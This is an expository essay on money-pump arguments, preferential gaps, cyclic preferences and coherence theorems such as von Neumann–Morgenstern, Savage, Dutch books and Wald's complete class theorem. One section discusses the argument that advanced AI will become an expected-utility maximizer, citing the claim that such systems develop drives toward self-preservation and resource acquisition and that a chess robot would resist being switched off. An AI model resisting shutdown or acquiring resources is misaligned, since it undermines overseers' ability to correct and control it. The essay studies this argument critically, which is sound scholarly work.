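# Incoherent Preferences and Dominated Strategies: When an Agent with Cyclic or Unranked Preferences Can Avoid Exploitation

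## Preferences, plans and dominated strategies

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices. Its orthodox branch, expected utility theory, sets conditions on the preferences of an agent, meaning a person or anything else that can deliberate and act. Preferences that meet these conditions are coherent. One old argument for the conditions is that an agent who breaks them, by having cyclic preferences or being unable to rank some options, may accept a series of trades that each look unobjectionable and end up with something worse than they could have had at the start. Philosophers and economists call such a series a money pump. They have known about money pumps since the 1950s but still disagree about how much they prove, largely because it is unclear whether a sensible agent with incoherent preferences would ever accept all the trades.

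### Preference, indifference and gaps

The basic notion is weak preference. "X ≿ Y" means that the agent regards X as at least as good as Y. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the argument, defines three further relations from it:

- X ≻ Y, strict preference: X ≿ Y, and it is not the case that Y ≿ X.
- X ∼ Y, indifference: X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X.
- X ∥ Y, a preferential gap: neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X.

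So there are two ways to lack a strict preference, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them. Most philosophers and decision theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices. On this view, an agent that has to choose between two options can pick one without having judged it at least as good as the other, so an agent that sometimes picks one and sometimes the other need not be indifferent. It would be indifferent if preferences were only dispositions to choose, as in the "revealed preference" theory popular among economists.

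An agent who prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. A practical way to tell which is to make one option slightly better. Most people are indifferent between two pots that each contain $10. If a dollar is added to the first pot, they prefer it, and if a dollar is removed instead, they prefer the second. Any improvement or worsening, however small, upsets indifference. But someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg.

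A sweetening of X, written X+, is an option just like X except that it is certain to be better in one respect the agent cares about. A souring, written X−, is just like X except that it is certain to be worse in one such respect. Money is a convenient way to sweeten or sour an option, but not the only one. An agent who does not care about money loses nothing by handing it over, so a critic would have to use something the agent does care about.

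In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) describes an agent with this attitude as having no preference between A and B, preferring A+ to A and B+ to B, but having no preference between A+ and B or between A and B+. This cannot be ordinary indifference. Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. If the agent were indifferent between A+ and B, and between B and A, it should also be indifferent between A+ and A. But it prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg without one.

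A gap need not survive every sweetening. Adding a million dollars to the egg might settle the preference, but there is still a gap if some small change would not. Gustafsson stipulates this as part of what "gap" means, with good reason. If we merely relabelled all of a perfectly coherent agent's indifferences as gaps, the agent would be no easier to exploit, so the label alone has no practical content. A supposed gap that any souring would close may as well count as indifference.

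Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank options in a certain way if one were to compare them. An agent can therefore have a preference between options she has never compared, much as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored their sum. Her preferences have a gap only if she would still leave the options unranked after comparing them.

### The axioms, and three ways to break them

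Options can be risky, so the theory applies to prospects, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. In expected utility theory there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome o, such that X ≿ Y exactly when

Σ u(o) · p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · p_Y(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of o under X. In words: weight the number for each outcome by its probability, add up, and prefer the larger total. For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, four axioms together guarantee that an agent's preferences fit this pattern. Two of them concern the ranking itself:

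- Completeness: for any X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. There are no gaps.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Whatever is at least as good as Y is also at least as good as anything Y matches or beats.

The other two concern gambles. Independence requires that an agent who prefers X to Y also prefer a chance of X to an equal chance of Y, when the gambles are otherwise the same. Continuity requires that if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.

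Two weaker conditions than transitivity also matter, because some money pumps need only these:

- Acyclicity: if X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ, then it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁. Strict preferences never run in a circle.
- Strong acyclicity: if X₁ ≿ X₂ ≿ … ≿ Xₙ, then it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁. A chain of options, each at least as good as the next, never ends in one that is strictly better than the first.

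Transitivity implies strong acyclicity, which in turn implies acyclicity. An example that Gustafsson takes from a 1956 paper by R. Duncan Luce shows that acyclicity does not imply strong acyclicity. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. The drinker is therefore indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three. There is no cycle of strict preferences, so acyclicity holds, but strong acyclicity fails.

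If preferences are complete, strong acyclicity and transitivity are equivalent. Suppose X ≿ Y ≿ Z but not X ≿ Z. Completeness then gives Z ≻ X, which strong acyclicity forbids. If preferences are incomplete, X and Z may be unranked, so an agent can satisfy strong acyclicity while violating transitivity.

This leaves three kinds of incoherent ranking to consider.

Some agents have cyclic preferences, such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. The coffee drinker develops them after starting to watch their sugar. They now prefer less sugar when they can't taste the difference, so they prefer one lump to two and two to three. But they still prefer three lumps to one, because they can taste that difference and like their coffee sweeter. Someone who always prefers what the majority prefers can also have cyclic preferences. This happens if a third of the voters rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the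 rest C, A, B.

Other agents, like the person with the egg and the album, have gaps in their preferences but satisfy the other requirements. Whether this is a failing is much more controversial. Many philosophers think that rationality governs the judgments an agent makes but doesn't require it to make one about every pair of options. Decision theorists more commonly require only that the gaps could be filled without breaking the other requirements, a demand the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Richard Jeffrey. A completion is a ranking that keeps all the agent's strict preferences and fills its gaps. The egg and the album allow several completions, since the album may go above the egg, below the egg with a dollar missing, or between the two. A cycle has no completion, because no ranking can keep all of its strict preferences.

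Finally, preferences can be intransitive without being cyclic, as when an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has no ranking between A and C. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, give a dated example in which a man holds that taking a wife is better than taking a mistress, and taking a mistress better than buying a yacht, but finds the wife and the yacht incomparable. They respond that the three options do not belong in one rational ranking, though either neighbouring pair might. This gap in the man's preferences is unusual because his other preferences already indicate how he should fill it, by ranking the wife above the yacht, which gives the only transitive completion.

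An agent can violate independence or continuity even if its preference ranking is complete and free of cycles. These violations show up only in its attitudes to risk.

### Trees, plans and losses

To see how any of these preferences might harm an agent, we have to look at choices made in sequence. A decision tree is a diagram of the choices and chance events an agent faces, in order, with an outcome at the end of each branch. In a very small tree, a woman owns the Fabergé egg (A). At the first choice, she can keep it, which ends the matter, or swap it for the wedding album (B). If she swaps, she faces a second choice, where she can keep the album or pay one dollar to swap it back for the egg (A−).

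A plan, or strategy, specifies what to choose at every point that the plan itself can reach. She has three:

| First choice | Second choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the egg | (never arises) | A |
| Swap | Keep the album | B |
| Swap | Swap back | A− |

A strategy is dominated if the agent strictly prefers the result of another plan that was available at the start. Swapping and swapping back is dominated because it yields A−, and she could have had A by doing nothing. It is also a sure loss, which is a dominated strategy that leaves the agent with a soured version of something she could have kept. If the last offer had been a silver spoon that she likes less than the egg, accepting it would have completed a dominated strategy but not a sure loss, because the spoon is not a soured version of the egg.

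A money pump is a series of offers meant to lead an agent to a sure loss. The agent is usually assumed to know the whole decision tree from the start, because anyone can lose money to a better-informed trader, even if nothing is wrong with their preferences.

What the agent does in a tree depends on its preferences and also on how it chooses over time. The literature distinguishes four approaches:

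- A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make.
- A naive agent picks the plan that looks best from where it stands and takes the next step of it, without asking whether it will stick to the plan later.
- A sophisticated agent uses backward induction: it starts from the end of the tree, predicts what it would choose there, and works back to the present choice in the light of those predictions.
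- A resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even at points where it would have chosen otherwise without the plan.

Sophisticated choice is the orthodox standard. It fits a principle Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which holds that what is rational at a point in the tree depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Resolute choice can conflict with this principle because it allows a past decision to affect what is rational now. Whether resolute choice is defensible despite this is one of the main points in dispute.

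Even the example of the egg and the album is a problem for backward induction. At the second point, the woman has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar. She therefore cannot predict from her preferences alone which she would take, or what swapping at the first point would lead to.

They also illustrate the distinction between forcing and non-forcing money pumps. A pump is forcing if the agent's preferences require every step towards the loss, and non-forcing if they permit every step but don't require all of them. The woman's preferences permit her to swap and then swap back, which leaves her a dollar down. But they also permit her to stop after swapping the egg for the album, in which case she has lost nothing by her own standards. A non-forcing pump therefore shows that an agent could end up with a loss, but it takes further argument to show that the preferences are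 to blame.

### The dean and the three contracts

The first published money pump appears in a 1955 paper by Davidson and colleagues, who got the idea from Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In Gustafsson's retelling, which is easier to follow, a university has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the full professorship to the associate one, since the prestige is worth more than the extra $500, and prefers the associate professorship to the assistant one for the same reason. But the candidate prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the extra $1,000 is worth more than the difference in rank.

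For a $20 bribe, the dean is willing to replace the candidate's offer of the full professorship with the assistant professorship. The candidate pays, then pays another $20 to move up to the associate professorship and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. The candidate now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer. Nothing in the candidate's preferences gives the dean a reason to stop there.

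The story relies on the small assumption that whenever the candidate strictly prefers one contract to another, they would pay some amount, however little, for the exchange. Without this assumption, they could hold cyclic preferences and refuse to pay for any exchange.

In the original, the dean is a "cynical department head", the bribes are $25, and the story stops as the third offer arrives. Davidson and his co-authors had already given a different argument against the candidate's preferences. They held that a rational choice selects an option to which the agent prefers no other, and the candidate has no such option, since they would prefer another contract to any they chose. This makes "dominated" an awkward term here. If all three contracts are available, every plan the candidate could follow is dominated simply because the preferences are cyclic. The additional objection to cyclic preferences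 is therefore the sure loss of paying $60 for a contract the candidate could have kept for free.

A candidate who chose myopically could not have avoided the loss, because at each step the preference for the next contract required the trade. The pump is forcing in that case. A candidate who knew beforehand that the dean had only three offers to make could have paid the first bribe, taken the assistant professorship, and left with a contract they liked better than their original one. Gustafsson has other sequences designed to exploit candidates with that much foresight, though resolute candidates have another way to avoid the loss, if that way is legitimate. The woman with the egg could have avoided her loss even more easily, by going home with the album. Losses like these bear on the preferences themselves only if better planning would not have prevented them. The question is whether incoherent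 preferences must still lead an agent to a dominated strategy when it knows the whole decision tree and thinks it through.

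## What the theorems on coherence do and do not prove

An agent that maximizes expected utility never follows a dominated strategy in a finite decision tree that it knows, and this is easy to prove. The converse, that an agent that never follows dominated strategies must be maximizing expected utility, is hard to prove. Several well-known theorems are often cited for the converse, but most of them prove something else.

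### Why expected-utility maximizers avoid dominated plans

Suppose now that the woman who can swap her Fabergé egg for the album, and then pay a dollar to swap back, has a utility for each outcome, including 10 for the egg and 9.9 for the egg less a dollar. Then she never ends up with the egg less a dollar, whatever the album is worth to her. If the album's utility is below 9.9, she would swap back at the second choice, and foreseeing this, she keeps the egg. If it is above 9.9, she would keep the album at the second choice, so her first choice is between the egg and the album. If it is exactly 9.9, she can't predict what she would do after swapping, but both possibilities are worse than keeping the egg, so she keeps it. Ties are harmless here because tied options have the same utility and so compare in the same way with every other option. An agent with a preferential gap between two options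 has no such shared utility to assign to them.

The general proof works backwards through the tree. At the last choice on any branch, the agent takes the option with the highest expected utility, so no plan does better from there. For an earlier point, the proof assumes that the agent does at least as well as any plan from every point that could come next.

- If the earlier point is a choice, the agent takes the most valuable branch. A rival plan has to take one of the same branches, and cannot get more out of it than the agent would.
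- If it is a chance event, the expected utility of a rival plan is the probability-weighted sum of what it gets on each branch. The agent gets at least as much on every branch, so its sum is at least as large.

Repeating this step leads back to the start of the tree. No plan available there has a higher expected utility than the one the agent follows, so the agent strictly prefers no other plan.

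The proof requires the tree to end, since otherwise there may be no last choice to start from. It also assumes that the agent's utilities stay the same and that its probabilities change only by conditioning on what it learns. The step for chance events relies on expected utility being a probability-weighted sum, so the proof does not extend to an agent with a complete and transitive ranking that violates independence. Even an agent that meets all these conditions may lose a bet, because the theorem only rules out plans that the agent itself considered worse than another available plan at the start.

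The converse would be that for every agent with incoherent preferences, there is a decision tree in which those preferences lead it to a dominated strategy. One tree in which an incoherent agent avoids dominated strategies would not refute this. The claim is ambiguous, because "lead" could mean that the preferences require the dominated strategy or only permit it.

### Representation theorems

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem people cite most often: preferences between prospects satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if some utility function represents them. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point, so multiplying every utility by two or adding a million to each makes no difference.

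The theorem implies that an agent that violates one of the axioms cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility. It does not show that the agent loses anything, because it contains no trades, no sequences of choices and no notion of a dominated strategy. Showing that a violation leads to a loss would require a separate argument for each axiom.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's theorem, from 1954, derives them from preferences as well. Savage starts with states of the world and with acts, where an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. As Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, summarizes the result, six postulates about preferences between acts yield a subjective probability P and a bounded utility function U such that the agent ranks acts with finitely many possible consequences by

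∫ U(a(s)) dP(s),

the average utility of act a over the states s, weighted by their probability. A seventh postulate extends this to all acts. This is more ambitious than the earlier theorem, but completeness and transitivity are again among the assumptions, and the conclusion is again about how one can describe the agent.

An agent with incomplete preferences can still be described mathematically. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) notes that the game theorist Robert Aumann thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, and gives a representation theorem without it, for acts in a quantum setting. The theorem uses a family of utility functions instead of a single one. On the usual reading, the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when every function in the family gives X at least as much expected utility. For the woman who doesn't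 rank the egg against the album, some functions put the egg higher and some the album, but all of them put the egg with a dollar above the egg without one. Such an agent violates completeness in an orderly way, but a representation theorem can't settle whether the violation must ever harm it.

### Dutch books

Dutch book theorems, unlike representation theorems, concern losses. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it won't. The agent will then pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and another $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. Exactly one of the tickets pays out, so the agent spends $1.20 to get $1 and loses $0.20 whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, the agent would sell the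 two tickets to a bookmaker for $0.80 and have to pay out $1, again losing $0.20.

The Dutch book theorem is that a set of bets like this exists whenever an agent's credences violate the axioms of probability. Its converse is that if the credences satisfy the axioms, no finite set of bets at the corresponding prices loses for certain. The converse holds because each bet has an expected gain of zero at its fair price, and expected gains add up, so the whole set has an expected gain of zero. A set that lost in every case would have a negative expected gain.

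A similar argument applies to changes of belief. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér 2024) gives an example with three possible states. The agent's credences in them are now 0.1, 0 and 0.9. It will soon learn whether the third state is the true one. If it isn't, its credences in the other two will be 0.9 and 0.1. Consider a bet that pays $1 in the first state, costs $9 in the second and does nothing in the third. The agent now values this bet at $0.10, so it would pay $0.05 for it. But whatever it learns, it will then value the bet at zero and sell it back for $0.01, for a certain loss of $0.04. For finitely many states, Hellman and Pintér prove that an agent avoids such a pump exactly when its earlier credences are a weighted average of its possible later ones. The agent in the example does not meet this condition, since any such average would make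 the first state nine times as likely as the second.

All of this constrains the agent's beliefs but hardly constrains its preferences between outcomes. The coffee drinker with cyclic preferences over lumps of sugar can be certain how many lumps are in each cup and have credences that no bookmaker could exploit. Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from conditions on how plausibilities combine, has the same limit.

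The argument also depends on several assumptions about preferences. A credence of 0.6 implies a price of $0.60 only if the agent values each extra cent equally, bets according to expected value, and has a single price at which it would either buy or sell. An agent could instead buy either ticket at $0.40 or less, sell either at $0.60 or more, and not trade at prices in between. Nobody can make a Dutch book against this agent, because every bet it accepts is at least fair if the chance of rain is one half. Yet it may well have a preferential gap between the ticket and fifty cents. Ruling that out would require an argument that agents must rank everything, which is what we wanted the theorem to provide.

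### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem, which goes back to Abraham Wald, comes closest to the converse we want. It concerns an agent that does not know which of finitely many states is the true one. The agent chooses a policy, which assigns a possibly random action to each observation it might make. A policy is dominated in this setting if another policy has higher expected utility in at least one state and lower expected utility in none.

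Take a farmer who makes no observations and does not know whether the summer will be wet or dry. The utilities are:

| Crop | Wet summer | Dry summer |
|---|---|---|
| Barley | 4 | 1 |
| Millet | 1 | 3 |
| Ordinary oats | 2 | 1.5 |
| Hardy oats | 3 | 2.5 |

Suppose first that hardy oats are not for sale. Tossing a fair coin between barley and millet is worth 2.5 in a wet summer and 2 in a dry one, so it dominates ordinary oats. No probability of a wet summer makes ordinary oats the best choice either, because they are at least as good as barley only if that probability is at most 0.2, and at least as good as millet only if it is at least 0.6. By contrast, no mixture of barley and millet dominates hardy oats, and they maximize expected utility if the probability of a wet summer is between 0.2 and 0.6.

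According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the states. The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in each state. If a policy is undominated, a flat surface separates the available points from all the points that would improve on it, and the slope of that surface gives the probabilities.

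This theorem does get from the absence of dominance to expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences over outcomes and derives probabilities from them. It therefore can't show that an agent must have such preferences. If the farmer left a good barley harvest and a good millet harvest unranked, there would be no utilities to put in the table, and so no points for the surface to separate. The derived probabilities would make sense of the farmer's choice, but they need not be the farmer's actual credences.

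### The argument about artificial agents

These theorems became important outside decision theory because of an argument about advanced AI. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improving systems will converge on the architecture described in von Neumann's work on microeconomics, and will develop drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Omohundro (2008) gave the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist being turned off without special precautions to prevent this.

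Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) makes the underlying reasoning more explicit. It retells the money pump with cyclic preferences over pizza toppings, and treats it as one instance of "a large family of coherence theorems" that connect incoherence with self-defeating behaviour. In another example, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than if she hadn't traded. No exchange rate between apples and oranges fits all three trades. This is a better example than the pizza because it assumes only that Alice likes having more of each fruit, not that she ranks apples against oranges.

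One can put the argument as follows:

1. There are theorems to the effect that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

People still make arguments of this kind. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, argues that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to go around a cycle, so competition may select for agents that look like maximizers, even if nobody designed them that way. This argument covers only cyclic preferences. The man who could not compare the wife and the yacht has intransitive preferences but no cycle.

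In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examines the theorems that people cite for the first premise and denies that any theorem supports it. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's involves dominated strategies, the Dutch book theorems are about credences, and the complete class theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. These mathematical points seem to me hard to dispute.

 

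Money-pump arguments connect the axioms with losses, but they are not theorems in the relevant sense, because they rest on substantive assumptions about how a rational agent chooses over time. Gustafsson offers only something close to a money pump for continuity, and his pumps for the other axioms assume completeness. If completeness is rejected, the case for those axioms is weaker too.

Some critics objected to the terminology, saying that the cited theorems are obviously about coherence, whatever one calls them. Thornley answered that he used the label as earlier authors had, for theorems linking departures from expected utility to dominated strategies. This disagreement matters little, since the first premise needs theorems of exactly that kind.

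A more substantial reply tries to derive the missing theorem in three steps. It first uses a money pump to establish transitivity, then exploits any gaps in the agent's preferences by swapping the unranked goods in whichever direction helps the exploiter, and finally applies the complete class theorem. Thornley responds that the money pump establishes only that strict preferences are acyclic, and that an agent with gaps can refuse the damaging swaps by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. If that policy is legitimate, the second step fails.

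Defenders also asked for a concrete example of behavior that is incoherent but not dominated. A rock does not qualify, since it is unexploitable only because it wants nothing. The demand is fair and can be met, up to a point. Suppose the woman is offered a choice between an album and an egg with a dollar, and takes the album. On another occasion, she is offered the same kinds of album and egg, without the dollar, and takes the egg. No utility function over these goods fits both choices, given that she prefers an egg with a dollar to an egg without one. Yet neither occasion, taken alone, offered her anything she preferred to what she took.

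Together, though, the two choices got her an egg and an album, and the opposite choices would have got her the same things plus a dollar. If she had known about both offers at the start, they would have formed a single tree, and her plan would have been dominated. Alice's trades go wrong in the same way. So whether there is a clean example depends partly on how much of an agent's life we count as one decision tree, and on how much of it the agent can foresee. This helps the defenders more than the theorems alone do, but someone still has to make the argument about foresight and planning.

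A weaker position is that the most capable agents will probably be close to expected-utility maximizers, even if no theorem guarantees it. Thornley allows that this may be right, but disputes the stronger claim that an agent that starts out powerful and incoherent will be under pressure to become a maximizer merely to avoid dominated strategies.

The post *Let's look for coherence theorems* proposes an exact statement of the missing theorem. It conjectures that in any single-player game, a strategy is dominated, state by state, by another strategy unless it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities and utilities. This is false. In the counterexample, a whole number is fixed and hidden before the player chooses whether to pass or name a number. Naming the hidden number loses, naming any other number wins, and passing is better than losing but worse than winning. Passing is undominated,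 because for every number, there is a state in which naming it loses. But passing never maximizes expected utility. Let g be the utility gained by winning rather than passing, and l the utility lost by losing rather than passing. Naming n has a higher expected utility than passing if the probability of n is below g/(g + l), and with infinitely many numbers to choose from, some number must be that improbable.

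The failure in this game depends on there being infinitely many numbers, not on gaps in the player's preferences, since the player ranks all three outcomes. With ten equally likely numbers, passing would maximize expected utility whenever l is at least nine times g.

### Coherent agents in infinite settings

Infinity also causes trouble for coherent agents, who looked safe. The trouble starts from a technical feature of Savage's theorem. Probabilities are finitely additive if the probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. They are countably additive if this also holds for an infinite sequence of events. Savage's postulates guarantee only finite additivity. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), Savage knew of no argument that requires countable additivity and preferred not to assume it.

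Without countable additivity, there can be a uniform probability over all the positive whole numbers. The even numbers have probability one half and each single number has probability zero, although the probability that some number comes up is one. Suppose an agent whose utility is equal to money is offered a free ticket that pays 1/n dollars if the number n comes up. The ticket pays something in every state, but it pays more than a cent only if n is below 100, which has probability zero. So its expected utility is at most one cent. The same reasoning works for any positive amount, so the expected utility must be zero, and the agent is indifferent between the ticket and nothing. Stinchcombe gives an example of this form and traces versions of it back to the 1960s.

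Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, found that the axioms lead to such violations whenever the range of utilities is rich enough and the probabilities are, loosely speaking, constructive. In *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, Li presents a more general result, proved jointly with Jingni Yang. If the consequences form an interval of real numbers, such as amounts of money, and there are countably many states, no preferences can satisfy both strict dominance and all of Savage's axioms. Strict dominance requires an agent to prefer f to g if f is at least as good in every state and better throughout some event of positive probability. The same result holds for uncountably many states under the axiom of constructibility, which the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute.

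The proof generalizes the ticket example. Savage's agent can always divide an event into two parts of equal probability, so no single state has positive probability. From this one can show that some event E has positive probability even though it is made up of a sequence of pieces E₁, E₂, E₃, ... that each have probability zero. Let g pay a constant amount x. Let f pay x outside E and x plus a small bonus on each piece, where the bonus shrinks towards zero along the sequence. The first N pieces contribute nothing to the expected utility, however large N is, and a large enough N makes the bonus on the remaining pieces as small as we like. So f and g have the same expected utility, although f pays more throughout E.

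The standard repair is to require countable additivity. The ticket then has positive expected utility, because in every state it pays more than 1/k for some whole number k, so for at least one k the states in which it pays more than 1/k must together have positive probability. *On rereading Savage* credits Villegas (1964) with the extra continuity condition that guarantees countable additivity, and Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) give a condition that does so in a more general version of Savage's approach. The drawback is that some sets of states no longer have a probability, so the agent cannot evaluate every conceivable act. Stinchcombe accepts a similar drawback but adds new states to hold the probability that seems to be missing. The two acts pay the same in those new states, so the apparent dominance disappears.

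Li regards this as a dilemma for anyone who wants coherence to apply to all possible strategies. That seems right for Savage's theorem in its original, unrestricted form, but the problem matters little in practice. As Wakker notes, strict dominance still holds for acts with finitely many outcomes, and in the ticket example the advantage is, with probability one, smaller than any given positive amount.

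A money pump due to Ernest Adams is harder to dismiss because the loss is substantial. In Stinchcombe's presentation, half of the agent's probability is spread uniformly over the whole numbers as before, and the other half is distributed so that each number n has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ overall. The probabilities of single numbers therefore add up to only one half. For every n, the agent is offered a bet that pays 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars for certain but costs $0.90 if n comes up. Each bet has a positive expected value, and so does any finite collection of them. But if the agent accepts them all, it receives $0.50 in certain payments and loses $0.90 on exactly one bet, for a net loss of $0.40 whatever happens. This is a Dutch book against credences that satisfy the finite axioms of probability, and it requires infinitely many bets. Countable additivity blocks this pump too, since the probabilities of single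 numbers would then add up to one, and the certain payments would have to total at least $0.90 for every bet to be acceptable.

No condition on probabilities helps with an infinite series of offers that involves no uncertainty. Gustafsson considers an agent who prefers more money to less. An exploiter offers to exchange A for A+, then A+ for A++, and so on forever. The agent can stop at any point and keep the gains, but an agent who accepts every offer has to return all the money and pay a little extra, ending with A−. Each trade looks like an improvement, and there is nothing wrong with preferring more money to less. Yet if being open to exploitation shows that preferences are irrational, this case seems to show that even this preference is irrational.

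Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require the agent to accept every offer. If it did, the agent would predict at the first offer that they would accept all the later ones. The choice would then be between A− and A, so rationality would require refusing the first offer. To show that rationality doesn't even permit accepting every offer, Gustafsson uses the stronger principle that a choice is irrational if it could rationally lead to something worse than every rationally permitted result of an alternative.

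This doesn't tell the agent where to stop. Always stopping at once would be a bad rule, because the exploiter could add an earlier stage at which the agent can pay a small sum to end the trading. An agent that stopped there would pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that the agent should act only on reasons it would still find compelling later. It would then leave with A, since any reason for stopping after, for example, seventeen trades would be arbitrary, and the agent would no longer find it compelling once the seventeenth trade was done.

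The agent still forgoes a sure gain. Wherever it stops, it would have preferred to stop one trade later, and accepting every offer is worse than refusing them all. Every available plan is therefore dominated, and this would be true for any agent that prefers more money to less. Gustafsson accepts this and concludes that a money-pump argument should count only a sure loss as a sign of irrationality, not a failure to collect a benefit, as when the agent ends up with A and has paid nothing.

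## The case that cyclic preferences lead to a sure loss

An infinite series of offers can lead anyone who prefers more money to less into a loss, so this vulnerability isn't specific to incoherent preferences. The case against cyclic preferences, however, needs only three offers. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) gives the best version, which targets an agent who knows about all three offers beforehand and thinks them through.

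Suppose the agent being exploited is the coffee drinker who has started to watch their sugar. Let A, B and C be cups with one, two and three lumps. The drinker prefers A to B and B to C because they want less sugar, but prefers C to A because they like sweet coffee. Both aims are ordinary, but together they produce the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

Let A− be a cup with one lump that costs the drinker a penny. We suppose they prefer one lump to two by more than a penny's worth, so A− ≻ B, and still prefer three lumps to one lump with the penny charge, so C ≻ A−.

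### The standard money pump, with and without foresight

The drinker starts with A. An exploiter offers to swap A for C, then C for B, and finally B for A at a price of one penny. A myopic drinker accepts all three swaps and ends up with A−, which is A less a penny, though they could have kept A by refusing the first swap.

A naive drinker might do no better. They aim for whichever result looks best, but it isn't obvious which one that is when for every cup there is another they like more. Gustafsson therefore considers a forgiving rule, which excludes an option only if some other option beats both it and everything it beats, where one option beats another if the agent prefers it. The rule excludes A−, because A beats both A− and B, the only option that A− beats. It permits A, B and C. So the naive drinker may aim for B and accept the first two swaps. Once they have B, they can no longer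 get A, and they pay the penny for A− because they prefer it to B.

A drinker with foresight reasons backward from the last offer, where they would pay to swap B for A− because they prefer A−. At the second offer, accepting B therefore means ending up with A−, while refusing means keeping C. They prefer C to A−, so they would refuse. This means that accepting the first offer leads to C, while refusing it means keeping A. They prefer C to A, so they accept the first offer, refuse the second, and end up with three lumps of sugar without having paid anything.

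The philosopher Frederic Schick made this point in 1986. In *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, Gustafsson (2024) grants that foresight stops the old money pump but argues that it doesn't stop every pump.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, had already found a way around it, which was to make the exploiter persistent. There are again three rounds, but the exploiter now repeats any offer that the drinker refuses. In the last round, the drinker accepts whatever the exploiter offers, because each swap is an improvement. Now go back to the second round:

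- If they hold C, accepting B leads on to A−, while refusing it only delays the swap to B. They prefer A− to B, so they accept.
- If they still hold A, accepting C leads on to B, while refusing it leads to C in the last round. They prefer B to C, so they accept.

The first offer is therefore a choice between ending up with A− and ending up with B. The drinker accepts, makes all three swaps, and loses a penny despite having foreseen everything.

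### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz found a simpler tree, which they call the Upfront Money Pump. It reverses the order of the offers and puts the payment first. The drinker again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the trading.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result the drinker expects from refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: pay a penny to keep one lump | A− | B | Accept |
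| Second: swap one lump for two | B | C | Accept |
| Third: swap one lump for three | C | A | Accept |

The table has to be read from the bottom. At the third offer, the drinker would take three lumps, because they prefer C to A. They foresee this, so they treat the second offer as a choice between B and C, and would take B. They foresee that too, so they treat the first offer as a choice between A− and B. They prefer A−, so they pay a penny for the cup they already had, which they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

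Paying the penny is the best thing the drinker can do at that point, given what they would do next, even though it looks absurd. Planning to refuse every offer wouldn't help, because they would abandon that plan as soon as someone offered them two lumps.

In an earlier tree of the same shape, Rabinowicz offered the agent a bonus for refusing every swap. An agent with cyclic preferences missed the bonus, but it only failed to gain a benefit. The new tree replaces the bonus at the end with a charge at the beginning, so the agent suffers a sure loss.

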